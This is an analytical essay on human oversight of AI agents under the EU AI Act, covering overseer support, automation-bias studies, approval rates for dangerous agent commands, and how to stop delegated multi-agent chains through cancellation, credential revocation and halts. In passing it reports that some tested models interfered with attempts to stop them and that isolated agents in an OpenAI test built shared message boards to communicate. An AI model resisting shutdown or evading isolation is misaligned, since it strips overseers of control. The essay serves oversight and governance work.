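| Competence | The overseer can judge a case without the system's answer | The officer assesses 50 old applications with the rankings hidden, and experienced recruiters compare the results with their own |
| Training | The overseer has practised on the system's known failures | The officer has worked through a failed register search and a misread career break |
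| Authority | The overseer can override and stop without asking anyone | The job description grants this power, and the officer's login can halt all rejections at any hour |
| Support | The overseer has time, evidence and protection after a mistake | The employer limits daily files, shows the evidence beside each rank and does not punish a reasonable stop that proves mistaken |

Several of these checks follow the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. The EDPS wrote it to help those institutions assess themselves, not as a test of legal compliance. It still deserves attention because the EDPS will also supervise the institutions' AI systems under the AI Act.

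The employer should set the time per case by timing careful reviews, not by dividing the number of files by the number of staff. If careful reviews take six minutes rather than the three assumed earlier, an officer can review at most 80 files a day, and the 800 flagged and sampled files take two weeks instead of one. The EDPS also recommends limiting the workload for each shift, assigning no other tasks during oversight, and giving breaks to people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions.

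Extra time won't help a recruiting officer who sees only the agent's result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and need to supervise it while it works. The officer therefore needs to see which searches the agent ran and what they returned.

People with a formal oversight role can also lack the power to change decisions. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

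Pay and targets can weaken authority less visibly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a design principle that overriding should not harm a person's career when a firm measures throughput. If an officer's bonus depends on the number of files closed each day, every careful override costs the officer money.

The EDPS warns that operators may also leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later proves right. Its checklist therefore calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. The AI Act contains no such protection, so the employer would have to write its own. A sensible policy would protect any stop that was reasonable on the evidence the officer had at the time, but not one the officer ordered to help a friend's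 application.

Training also has to explain what the job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which organisers asked people to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They later proposed concentrating on unusual answers, tests with no points or full points, and students whom the system had narrowly failed. An officer with 6,000 applications needs to learn this selective approach before starting work, because redoing the ranking by hand would take weeks.

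### Whether overseers correct errors

Even a well-supported overseer may not improve the results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people could not perform the oversight the policies expected, so the policies gave false reassurance and made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He also thought that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions offered only superficial protection, since an agency can avoid them by adding a person who changes nothing.

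The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested oversight on people who make such decisions for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

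One group of 460 chose without help. A second group of 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who worked alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

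Yet the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the professionals' choices to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

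The two findings are compatible. The AI influenced each choice only weakly, but over thousands of choices this was enough to change which applicants succeeded, and the professionals resisted discriminatory advice no more than other advice. This is a problem for Article 14(4)(b), which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Training that only made officers more sceptical could lead them to reject good advice along with the bad.

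In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer can fix both problems by giving that guidance and by telling officers, for example, how candidates they had promoted against the ranking performed in job interviews.

The experiment is a limited test of oversight because the professionals chose between pairs of strangers for small sums, and the researchers measured the AI's influence on them, not the share of its errors they caught. Medical studies come closer. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic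 AI* cites a similar 2020 result for dermatologists.

Early results may not last either. The same work describes Megan Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A deployer that checks its overseers only in the first month could miss this change.

Later evidence supports Green's warning that adding a person does not reliably correct a system, but it complicates his explanation, because overseers may trust a system too much or too little. The evidence is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most empirical studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few recruitment studies compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

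### How people supervise agents

Data on AI agents come from real use, but mostly from one company and one kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeded 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work an agent does after a user's message until it next stops. Anthropic interprets this difference as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed. It argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, a conclusion that benefits a company selling agents but also matches the less demanding reading of Article 14.

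The interruption figures do not show that these users catch more errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. On the company's wider platform, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

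Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers had to approve an agent's commands during coding sessions, and the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

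An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding a human check to the classifier would have stopped only six more, and 110 dangerous commands would still have passed both checks.

Anthropic published these results to promote the classifier, and the testers worked on throwaway projects where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own code might do better, though users approve 97% of individual permission requests in ordinary use, which gives little reason for confidence. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan, but people seem to think harder about one plan than about each command in a long series.

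For a recruiting agent, this suggests asking the officer to approve the plan first, including which registers to search and which results will trigger a rejection. After that, the officer would approve only doubtful or irreversible actions. A classifier could select those actions, but the overseer must still be human. Anthropic itself recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

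### When oversight removes more errors than it adds

Overseers also override correct results, so their detection rate alone doesn't determine whether they reduce errors overall. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer corrects 30 of those but also overrides 4% of the 950 correct ones, which is 38. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 58, because 20 of the original errors remain and the overseer adds 38.

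Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With 5% of outputs wrong, there are 19 correct outputs for each wrong one, so *d* has to be more than 19 times *f* for oversight to reduce errors. The table gives the false-override rate at which it stops doing so.

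| Share of outputs that are wrong | Overseer corrects 30% of errors | Overseer corrects 60% | Overseer corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

The better the system, the harder it is for an overseer to improve on it. If only 1% of rankings are wrong, an officer who corrects 60% of them must leave at least 99.4% of the correct ones alone to reduce errors overall. This is a good reason to send officers the doubtful files first. If the rankings are wrong in 20% of the 600 files with a warning sign, the same officer could wrongly override nearly 15% of the correct ones and still reduce errors.

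An employer can check whether the condition holds without knowing all three rates. If each correct override removes one error, the condition holds exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 30 of 68 (44%) were right. Experienced recruiters could review a sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the system. This would show whether the officer's changes help, but not how many errors the officer missed. To find those, the employer would have to run drills or check results that nobody changed.

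Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. If the 30 corrections rescue qualified candidates from rejection and the 38 mistakes only give weaker candidates an interview, the employer may reasonably prefer the 58 errors to the original 50. The overseer is worth having if a wrongful rejection is at least 1.27 times as bad as a wasted interview. That changes if the officer's mistaken overrides mostly favour people like the officer, because the oversight would then cause discrimination. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from researchers in several disciplines, expects oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

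Stopping the system needs a separate calculation because one justified stop can prevent hundreds of errors. If a false alarm delays recruitment by a day and a justified stop saves 300 candidates from wrongful rejection, the employer should accept several false alarms for each justified stop. An officer who is too unreliable to override individual rankings can therefore still be useful for stopping the system.

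A high rate of justified overrides suggests a flaw in the system's design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the EDPS advises against putting it into service until its design is fixed.

### Who takes the blame

These figures make it easy to predict that an overseer will miss errors, but the overseer can still easily be blamed for them afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Fink's "liability sponge" is a similar idea.

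The Parliament Magazine recounts how a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had driven itself for nearly 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to take over. The recruiting officer could also have too little time to intervene. An employer that demands 300 reviews a day allows 96 seconds for each, even though the officer's name is on the file when a rejected candidate complains.

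Defenders of human oversight can reply that this is a fault in how organisations arrange the work. Green himself proposed moving the burden from individuals to institutions. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend oversight by the whole organisation. The professionals they interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an employer that wants fair overrides has to make fairness one of its stated interests.

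Workload limits are the most concrete part of this reply. They work only if the employer hires more officers or accepts lower output when officers are absent. The EDPS adds that a failure should lead to a review of its root cause, not a search for someone to blame. Such a review might find that a software update had made the officer's training obsolete.

Both firms also have their own legal duties, and the officer's mistake does not excuse either firm from them. The vendor must meet the Act's accuracy and design requirements however diligent the officer is. Article 26(2) requires the employer to provide the necessary support, so evidence that the officer had 96 seconds per file counts against the employer.

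This answers the objection about the firms' liability under the Act, but it does little for the officer, who can still be disciplined at work and has no defence under the Act if someone sues under national law. Employers outside platform work could reduce the risk of discipline by copying the Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers into their contracts.

Agents make responsibility harder to assign because nobody reviews most of their actions. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance should answer for what follows, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. They distinguish failures in specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, complying with them, and inspecting the results. In the recruiting example, those responsible for each failure might be, in the same order, the manager who chose the rejection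 criteria, the staff who configured the agent, the vendor whose agent ignored its instructions, and the officer who checked the outcome.

That division protects the officer only if the officer did not also have to do all the other jobs, and if the employer recorded who decided what. For example, if the officer asked for a limit of 80 files a day and a manager set 300, the records should show the request, the refusal and the manager's name.

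## Stopping work that an agent has delegated to other agents

Even an officer with the training, time and authority to order a stop can stop only the agents that the control reaches. Suppose the officer finds a fault in the ranking and presses the vendor's stop button, which ends the orchestrating agent's program. The ranking sub-agent is halfway through a batch of applications and won't contact the orchestrating agent until it has finished. The messaging sub-agent has a queue of rejections to send. The outside firm's checking agent has registers to search, and nobody has told the firm about the stop. All three agents still have valid permissions and instructions, so they keep working.

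Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example of work that continues after it appears to have stopped. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with another firm. Its operator then cancels the task, receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded, withdraws the agent's credential and sees the agent's program end. The operator's observations are all accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote program can still turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

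Timers, automatic retries and separately issued credentials can also remain active after the agent that created them has been shut down. In the recruitment chain, a batch of letters scheduled for Monday would go out even if the officer had shut down the orchestrating agent on Friday.

### Where a halt can take effect

Perez identifies six sites at which someone could halt an agentic system. A halt at any one of them is partial.

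| Site | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model produces nothing further | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The agent's program may retry or use another tool | Deployer |
| The server that runs the agent's program | The program ends | The program may start again on another server | Deployer or cloud operator |
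| The servers that run the model | The model answers no requests | The agent's program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Computation on them ends | Work on other processors | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects on outside systems | Utility or data centre |

Each agent in a chain has its own set of these sites. The firm that supplies the vendor's model could refuse all requests from the vendor's account, which would stop the vendor's agents from producing new output. The checking agent would keep running if it used a different firm's model.

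For recruitment software, the interfaces to tools are usually the best place to block an agent, because agents do most harm to candidates through a few of them. According to Nannini and colleagues, a recruitment agent typically connects to applicant-tracking software, a calendar, email and an internal HR database. An agent that can't email a rejection might put it in a calendar invitation, so the block has to cover every route to a candidate.

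Cutting off processors or power is a poor way for an employer to stop an agent. Switching off a data centre would interrupt service to many other customers and may corrupt the logs that show which candidates the system rejected. Perez describes proposals for chips that would work only while someone periodically renewed their authorisation. But none of the AI governance instruments in force that he surveyed covers a halt at the processors, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program. Nor does any of them provide for a halt at several sites at once, which a chain of agents usually needs.

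### The order of a stop

A stop order for the whole recruitment chain has seven parts:

1. Identify every live task and the agent that assigned it.
2. Block new delegation.
3. Send a cancellation for each task.
4. Revoke the credentials under which the agents act.
5. Deal with actions in progress.
6. Confirm that each agent has halted.
7. Repair the effects of completed actions.

The vendor can cancel tasks and revoke credentials at the same time, since a slow reply from one agent shouldn't leave the others with working credentials. However, an agent may need some access to clean up. If the vendor revokes everything at once, the messaging sub-agent can't release the interview rooms it has reserved. The vendor could leave it permission only to cancel reservations.

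The vendor needs to keep the list of tasks up to date while the system runs, because it can't start compiling one when the emergency begins. The list should record who assigned each task, which credentials the task uses and when they expire. Nannini and colleagues regard a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's most basic compliance task. That inventory covers what the agents could reach, so the vendor still needs the live task list to see what they are doing now.

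*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such a record without relying on the agents' own reports. An agent can delegate only through a control program on its computer, which checks the permission and records the new task and its parent before passing the task on.

A record of this kind usually does not extend into another firm's system. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different developers assign tasks to one another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows them to do this without access to each other's internal workings. The vendor can therefore see the task it gave the checking agent, but not necessarily whether that agent passed part of it on. The vendor can fill that gap only through the contract with the outside firm.

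Blocking new delegation keeps the list of tasks from growing, but the block has to cover new agents as well as existing ones. During security tests at OpenAI in July 2026, agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Zhan and colleagues report that within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, which about 1,200 agents used. Perez treats the shared channel as another place to interrupt agents' work, in addition to the six he lists.

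### Requests to cancel and enforced halts

A request to cancel stops an agent or tool only if the recipient complies. An enforced halt works whatever the recipient does, for example because the operating system ends its program or the mail server rejects its emails.

The main protocols for connecting agents let one agent send another a request to stop work. In A2A, each cancellation request names a single task, so a vendor with 300 open tasks at the outside firm has to send 300 requests. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, states that if the agent supports cancellation, the caller should expect no more updates about the task, but the absence of updates doesn't prove that the work has ended. Zhu and Wang describe cancellation in A2A as an attempt that doesn't guarantee that all the work delegated under the task has stopped.

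The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI systems to tools and data, makes cancellation optional. The system that made a request can send a notification to cancel it. Under the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), closing the connection on which a web-based tool would send its reply also counts as cancellation. The requesting system should cancel in the same way when a request takes too long.

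Model Context Protocol's optional *Tasks* extension lets a tool return a reference number immediately and finish a longer job later. Closing the original connection doesn't stop such a job, because the tool has already replied, so the vendor's software has to send a separate command to cancel it. The tool's server determines case by case whether to handle a request this way, so a stop control that can only close connections, or only send cancel commands, will miss some of the work.

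Cancellation can also fail inside a single firm's software. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Every framework had at least one common configuration in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The usual cause was a tool that ran separately from the main program and never received the cancellation message. Khan used no AI model in these tests, so the fault lay in ordinary control software.

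In a further test, Khan ran the same job twice on Temporal, a system for managing long-running software tasks. The version that regularly checked in with Temporal received the cancellation and took no action, while the version that never checked in completed its action even after the cancellation. This suggests that a tool that sends letters should check for a stop order immediately before sending each one.

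An enforced halt is simplest on a computer that the vendor controls. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), the orchestrator can kill the process that runs a subtask, mark the subtask as cancelled and keep it on record. Tasks that depend on its result then receive a placeholder, unless someone changes those dependencies. In the recruitment chain, stopping a register search would push a qualified lawyer down the list if the ranking sub-agent treats a cancelled search as a failed one.

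The vendor can halt agents elsewhere by blocking their actions before they take effect. Khan built a separate program that must approve every action before it happens. It blocked every type of failure he had measured and added about a millisecond to each action. It works only if every action passes through it, so it would not stop a sub-agent from sending email through its own account.

Some tested models have interfered with attempts to stop them, so enforcement must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

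### Revoking credentials

Revocation withdraws the digital keys that let an agent use a mailbox, a database or another agent. It often doesn't take effect immediately, because many services accept a key until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares such a key to a stored copy of a permission that existed when the key was issued.

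Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-software company Okta, simulated an agent that performed 100 operations in each time step. With keys that lasted 60 steps, the agent could carry out 6,000 unauthorised operations after revocation. Immediately notifying every key holder reduced this to 500, because the notice took five steps to arrive, but one offline agent can hold up the whole notification process. A key that expired after 50 uses allowed only 50 unauthorised operations, however fast the agent worked. The simulation leaves out much of what happens in real networks, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that works at a steady rate.

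Delegation makes revocation harder because a sub-agent may hold a key derived from its parent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking the orchestrating agent's authority should automatically invalidate every key derived from it, without separate instructions to sub-agents. This would save time only if the services that accept those keys check whether the original authority still exists. Some systems let an agent create a key with narrower permissions for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, as calling revocation across such chains "largely unsolved".

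Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation make revocation more precise. If all the vendor's agents share one login to the mail server, the vendor has to cut off all of them or none. With separate identifiers, the vendor can revoke the messaging sub-agent's key without cutting off the others. Authenticated delegation adds verifiable evidence of who authorised the sub-agent, for which task and within what limits. In Zhan and colleagues' system, a sub-agent can do only what both its parent's permissions and the administrator's rules allow. None of these measures stops delegated work by itself. As Parakhin notes, existing work deals mainly with establishing a chain of delegation, which is easier than dismantling one.

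Verifying who ordered a stop also becomes harder in a chain of delegation, because each firm that accepts stop orders gives an impostor another way to halt the system. The vendor, the employer and the outside firm should agree in advance how to verify stop orders.

If sub-agents use short-lived keys that their parent agent must keep renewing, they lose access within minutes after the parent disappears, even if nobody remembers that they exist. The vendor should apply the same rule to scheduled jobs, which might otherwise start a week later with their own keys. For a system whose sudden loss would endanger people, such as one that answers emergency calls, expiry would have to trigger a handover to staff.

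Some sub-agents have several parents. The outside firm's checking agent may work for twenty employers, so the vendor can't reasonably demand that the firm shut it down for all of them. But if the agent keeps running, work left over from the stopped recruitment system could continue under another customer's permission. Zhu and Wang propose letting a piece of work continue only if the firm links it to a current permission that doesn't depend on the revoked one. Under this rule, the firm would stop only the checks for the employer whose recruitment system was stopped.

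People outside the chain may not know about the revocation. At common law, the legal tradition of England, Ireland and the United States, a firm that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and has no notice that its authority has ended. If the recruiting agent orders paid background checks a minute after revocation, the employer might still have to pay for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording when the revocation was made and when it reached the controls on each agent. A contract would settle who bears any loss incurred while someone could still rely on the agent's authority.

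### Actions in progress and completed effects

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone. The vendor therefore needs a rule for each stage of an operation.

| Stage when the stop arrives | Recruitment example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent has chosen a candidate to reject | Drop the action |
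| Waiting | The letter is on the mail server | Hold or delete the letter |
| Under way | The agent has updated half of a candidate's record | Finish the update or restore the old record |
| Unknown | The agent sent a booking request and received no reply | Ask the receiving service what happened |
| Complete | The candidate has read the rejection | Withdraw the letter and reopen the application |

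If the vendor does not know whether a booking succeeded, it may repeat the booking and give the candidate two interviews, or wrongly assume that it succeeded and leave the candidate with none. Giving each operation a permanent identifier helps, because a service that supports these identifiers can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.

The same identifiers are useful when the system restarts. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph he tested resume a paused step from its beginning, so they repeat any action taken in that step before the pause. A recruiting agent built this way could resend every letter it had sent in the interrupted step.

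Disclosing data is harder to undo than a mistaken booking. If an agent has sent 200 candidates' names to another firm, revoking that firm's access doesn't remove the copies it already has. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act in a person's online accounts, argues that revocation should also trigger any duties to delete data or limit how long a firm keeps it. The vendor could write this into its contracts, but it would still rely on the other firm to delete the names.

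### Confirming that the chain has halted

After a stop order, the officer needs to know which agents have halted. Zhu and Wang classify each agent as stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. An agent that sends no reply remains indeterminate however long the operator waits. Treating silence as success would be convenient for the vendor, but the officer would not know whether the agent had halted.

Separate confirmations can also be misleading when a message is in transit. Suppose the vendor's software reports that it has nothing waiting to go out, then sends a request. The outside firm reports that it has nothing waiting to come in, then receives that request. Each report was true when made, but together they wrongly suggest that the work is over. The two firms can avoid this by matching the requests sent against the requests received.

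Zhu and Wang tested their method on simulated late actions, without real outside services. Late actions got through in the two runs that used only cancellation, and in one that withdrew authority at its source but had no barrier where the action would take effect. They were blocked in the runs with both measures, and in runs where a program restarted or an outdated process tried to act. The test was small and Zhu and Wang designed it themselves, but it supports putting a barrier at the mail server as well as revoking the agent's authority.

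The barrier also makes an indeterminate answer less dangerous. If the outside firm can't confirm that its checking agent has halted, the vendor can refuse all further results from it. The agent might keep searching registers for an hour, but its searches would no longer affect any candidate's ranking. Refusing results would not be enough if the agent could also write to universities or former employers, because those messages would not pass through the vendor's systems.

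### Pausing only the affected branches

A full stop also halts work that has nothing wrong with it. A narrower stop, such as holding only the rejections that relied on a register that was offline, requires the system to track which tasks depend on which.

In Khan's tests, five of the six frameworks could pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, other actions from the same step went ahead during the pause. For example, a recruiting agent might plan to reject a candidate, which needs approval, and in the same step to give that candidate's interview slot to someone else, which does not. By the time the officer refuses the rejection, someone else already has the slot.

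In tests on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, pausing for approval held back every later step but not the one already under way. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that depended on the approval or the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did. Khan also ran the software with real models on tasks he had written to make the problem possible, and 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause. On a more realistic set of customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem would probably be less common in ordinary use.

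Faulty information can also pass between agents that did not delegate work to each other, so a plan of who delegated what to whom is not enough to find every affected task. For example, a wrong register result goes from the checking agent to the ranking sub-agent and then to the messaging sub-agent, none of which delegated work to another. Stopping the checking agent and everything below it would leave the other two working with the wrong result.

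Zhan and colleagues measured this problem in a smart-home service running on their test system. One agent supplied a schedule containing an error, and an assistant read it and sent commands to a lamp. A separate agent controlled two other devices and never used the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

Blocking the faulty schedule at its source came too late to stop 13 more wrong commands from reaching the lamp. Blocking every device command prevented all 13 but also halted an unrelated agent. Tracing which tasks had used the schedule and pausing only those prevented the wrong commands and let the unrelated agent continue. A narrower version removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant could then keep answering questions, but many of its answers still relied on the faulty schedule.

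For the recruiting vendor, the narrower version would block rejections but let the ranking continue. That would be acceptable if nobody used the ranking in the meantime, but not if hiring managers were still reading it.

Selective pausing requires a complete record of what each agent has read and someone to identify where the fault began. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the agents don't actively try to evade the controls. If the officer doesn't know the source of a fault, or suspects that an agent is acting outside the record, a full stop is safer. The vendor should therefore offer both controls and make the full stop easier to find.

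### How many actions a late stop allows

A stop always comes some time after the fault begins. If an agent acts at a steady rate, the number of actions between the start of the fault and the moment the stop takes effect is:

*actions* = *rate* × (*detection time* + *decision time* + *propagation time*)

Parakhin's calculation covers only the last of these delays, from the start of revocation until the agent loses its authority. The time an overseer takes to notice the fault and decide what to do can matter more.

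Suppose the messaging sub-agent sends 40 wrong rejections a minute. The officer takes five minutes to detect the fault and another two to decide on a stop.

| Control | Time until sending ends | Wrong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials last 10 more minutes | 17 minutes | 680 |
| Revocation takes effect within 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 300 |
| Each permission allows 200 messages | 5 minutes | 200 |

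Faster revocation saves 380 candidates from a wrong rejection. Speeding it up further could stop at most 20 of the remaining 300 messages, because the other 280 go out before the officer orders the stop. Detecting the fault in one minute instead of five would prevent another 160 wrong rejections. A rule that stops the sub-agent automatically when a warning appears would remove the two minutes of decision time and prevent 80. This rule is an example of the conditions that Baum and colleagues want people to set before an agent starts work.

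The limit of 200 messages holds even if no one notices the fault, but only if the permission doesn't renew automatically. With automatic renewal, the sub-agent would receive a second permission after five minutes, before the officer had decided to revoke anything. If it discovered the revocation only when the second permission ran out, it would have sent 400 messages.

The limit must also apply to the right group of agents. If three sub-agents may each send 200 messages, together they can send 600. A shared limit avoids this by having each agent reserve part of the total before it acts, so the others can't use the same part.

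Limits also have a drawback. Sending one message to each of 6,000 candidates would require 30 permissions, or one every five minutes at this rate, and an officer who had to renew each one would soon approve them without looking. It would be more sensible to require a brief check of a few letters from each batch, or to apply the limit only to rejections.

The number of wrong letters sent also depends on how the stop order travels. If it has to pass through three agents in turn and each takes 30 seconds, sending ends after 8.5 minutes and the total rises from 300 to 340. Sending the order directly to every agent avoids this delay. A 24-hour hold on the mail server would do more than any of these measures, provided that the stop covered the server, because all the wrong letters would still be there when the officer pressed the button.

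### What Article 14 requires of a stop across agents

Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to halt the high-risk AI system. If the sub-agents are part of that system, a button that stops only the orchestrating agent is not enough, because the sub-agents keep running. The stop must reach every sub-agent inside the system or prevent its work from having any further effect. This is the most secure conclusion about delegation because it follows from the article's wording once the boundary of the system is clear.

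It is more debatable whether a request to cancel is enough. The article permits a stop button "or a similar procedure" that "allows" the system to halt, and a provider could argue that sending cancellations is such a procedure. That argument is reasonable if the recipient reliably obeys and its actions are easy to undo. It is weak for an agent that sends rejections, because an officer who can only request a halt does not control whether it happens. For such an agent, the requirement that people be able to effectively oversee the system supports an enforced halt.

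The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow different controls for different sub-agents. If a checking agent only reads public registers, refusing its results may be enough. The messaging sub-agent's letters need a block that it can't bypass. The article doesn't require agent identifiers, short-lived credentials or limits on the number of messages, but a provider that uses none of them will find it harder to explain how its stop works.

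The legal basis for requiring confirmation that an agent has stopped is less certain. Perez finds that none of the Act's duties to notify other parties about a risk requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. However, Article 14(4) also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system's operation. An officer who can't tell whether the messaging sub-agent has stopped can't usefully monitor it, so a provider should at least show which agents have stopped and which have not replied.

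The article does not require a stop to take effect before any harm occurs, or to act on processors or the power supply. The duty to provide a stop also does not require the provider to undo completed actions, although the separate power to reverse an output will often require a way to correct them. Selective pausing is optional as long as the officer can stop the whole system safely.

The hardest case is a sub-agent that the provider can neither halt nor isolate. Article 14 binds the provider but not the outside firm running the sub-agent, so the provider would have to depend on that firm's goodwill, which is unreliable. Perez recalls that the effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, depended on a voluntary coalition of security companies, internet registries and service providers. One participant said that the coalition could not force anyone to act,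 because they would quit. A provider that relies on voluntary cooperation to stop an outside agent can't show that its system will halt. It should leave that agent out of the chain, or give it only work that affects nobody else and whose results the provider can refuse.

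## Testing and documenting the controls

Before the recruiting vendor sells its system, it must produce evidence that people can override and stop the system. Under the AI Act, this evidence consists of documents that the vendor writes and logs that the system generates.

| Evidence | What it must cover | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | An assessment of the oversight measures, and test reports | Authorities, and an outside assessment body if one is involved |
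| Instructions for use (Article 13(3)(d)) | The oversight measures, including ways of interpreting the output | The deployer |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Events that help people to identify risks and monitor the system | Whoever holds them, and authorities on request |

*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that point 2(e) of Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures. Article 9 also requires the provider to test before the sale that the system meets the high-risk requirements, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider therefore has to decide what counts as a successful stop before testing it. Point 2(g) of Annex IV requires dated and signed reports of these tests. Together, these provisions require more than a justification of the chosen controls, although the reference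 in point 2(e) to the measures "needed" under Article 14 might suggest that a justification is enough.

The instructions for use should tell the employer which agents the stop control halts, how long this takes and what happens to unfinished tasks. Article 13 does not entitle the employer to the test report. An employer that wants to see the report should make access to it a condition of purchase.

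Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, but does not mention overrides or stop orders. The log must identify the people who verified a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification. Even so, an employer can hardly monitor a recruiting system if its logs don't show when someone stopped it.

The employer and the vendor must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties don't cover logs that only the outside firm holds, so the vendor's contract with that firm should require it to keep them.

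### Who checks the evidence

For most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, providers assess their own systems' compliance. A provider checks its documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and can then sell the system without any outside body testing the stop button. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation later, but may not do so until something has gone wrong.

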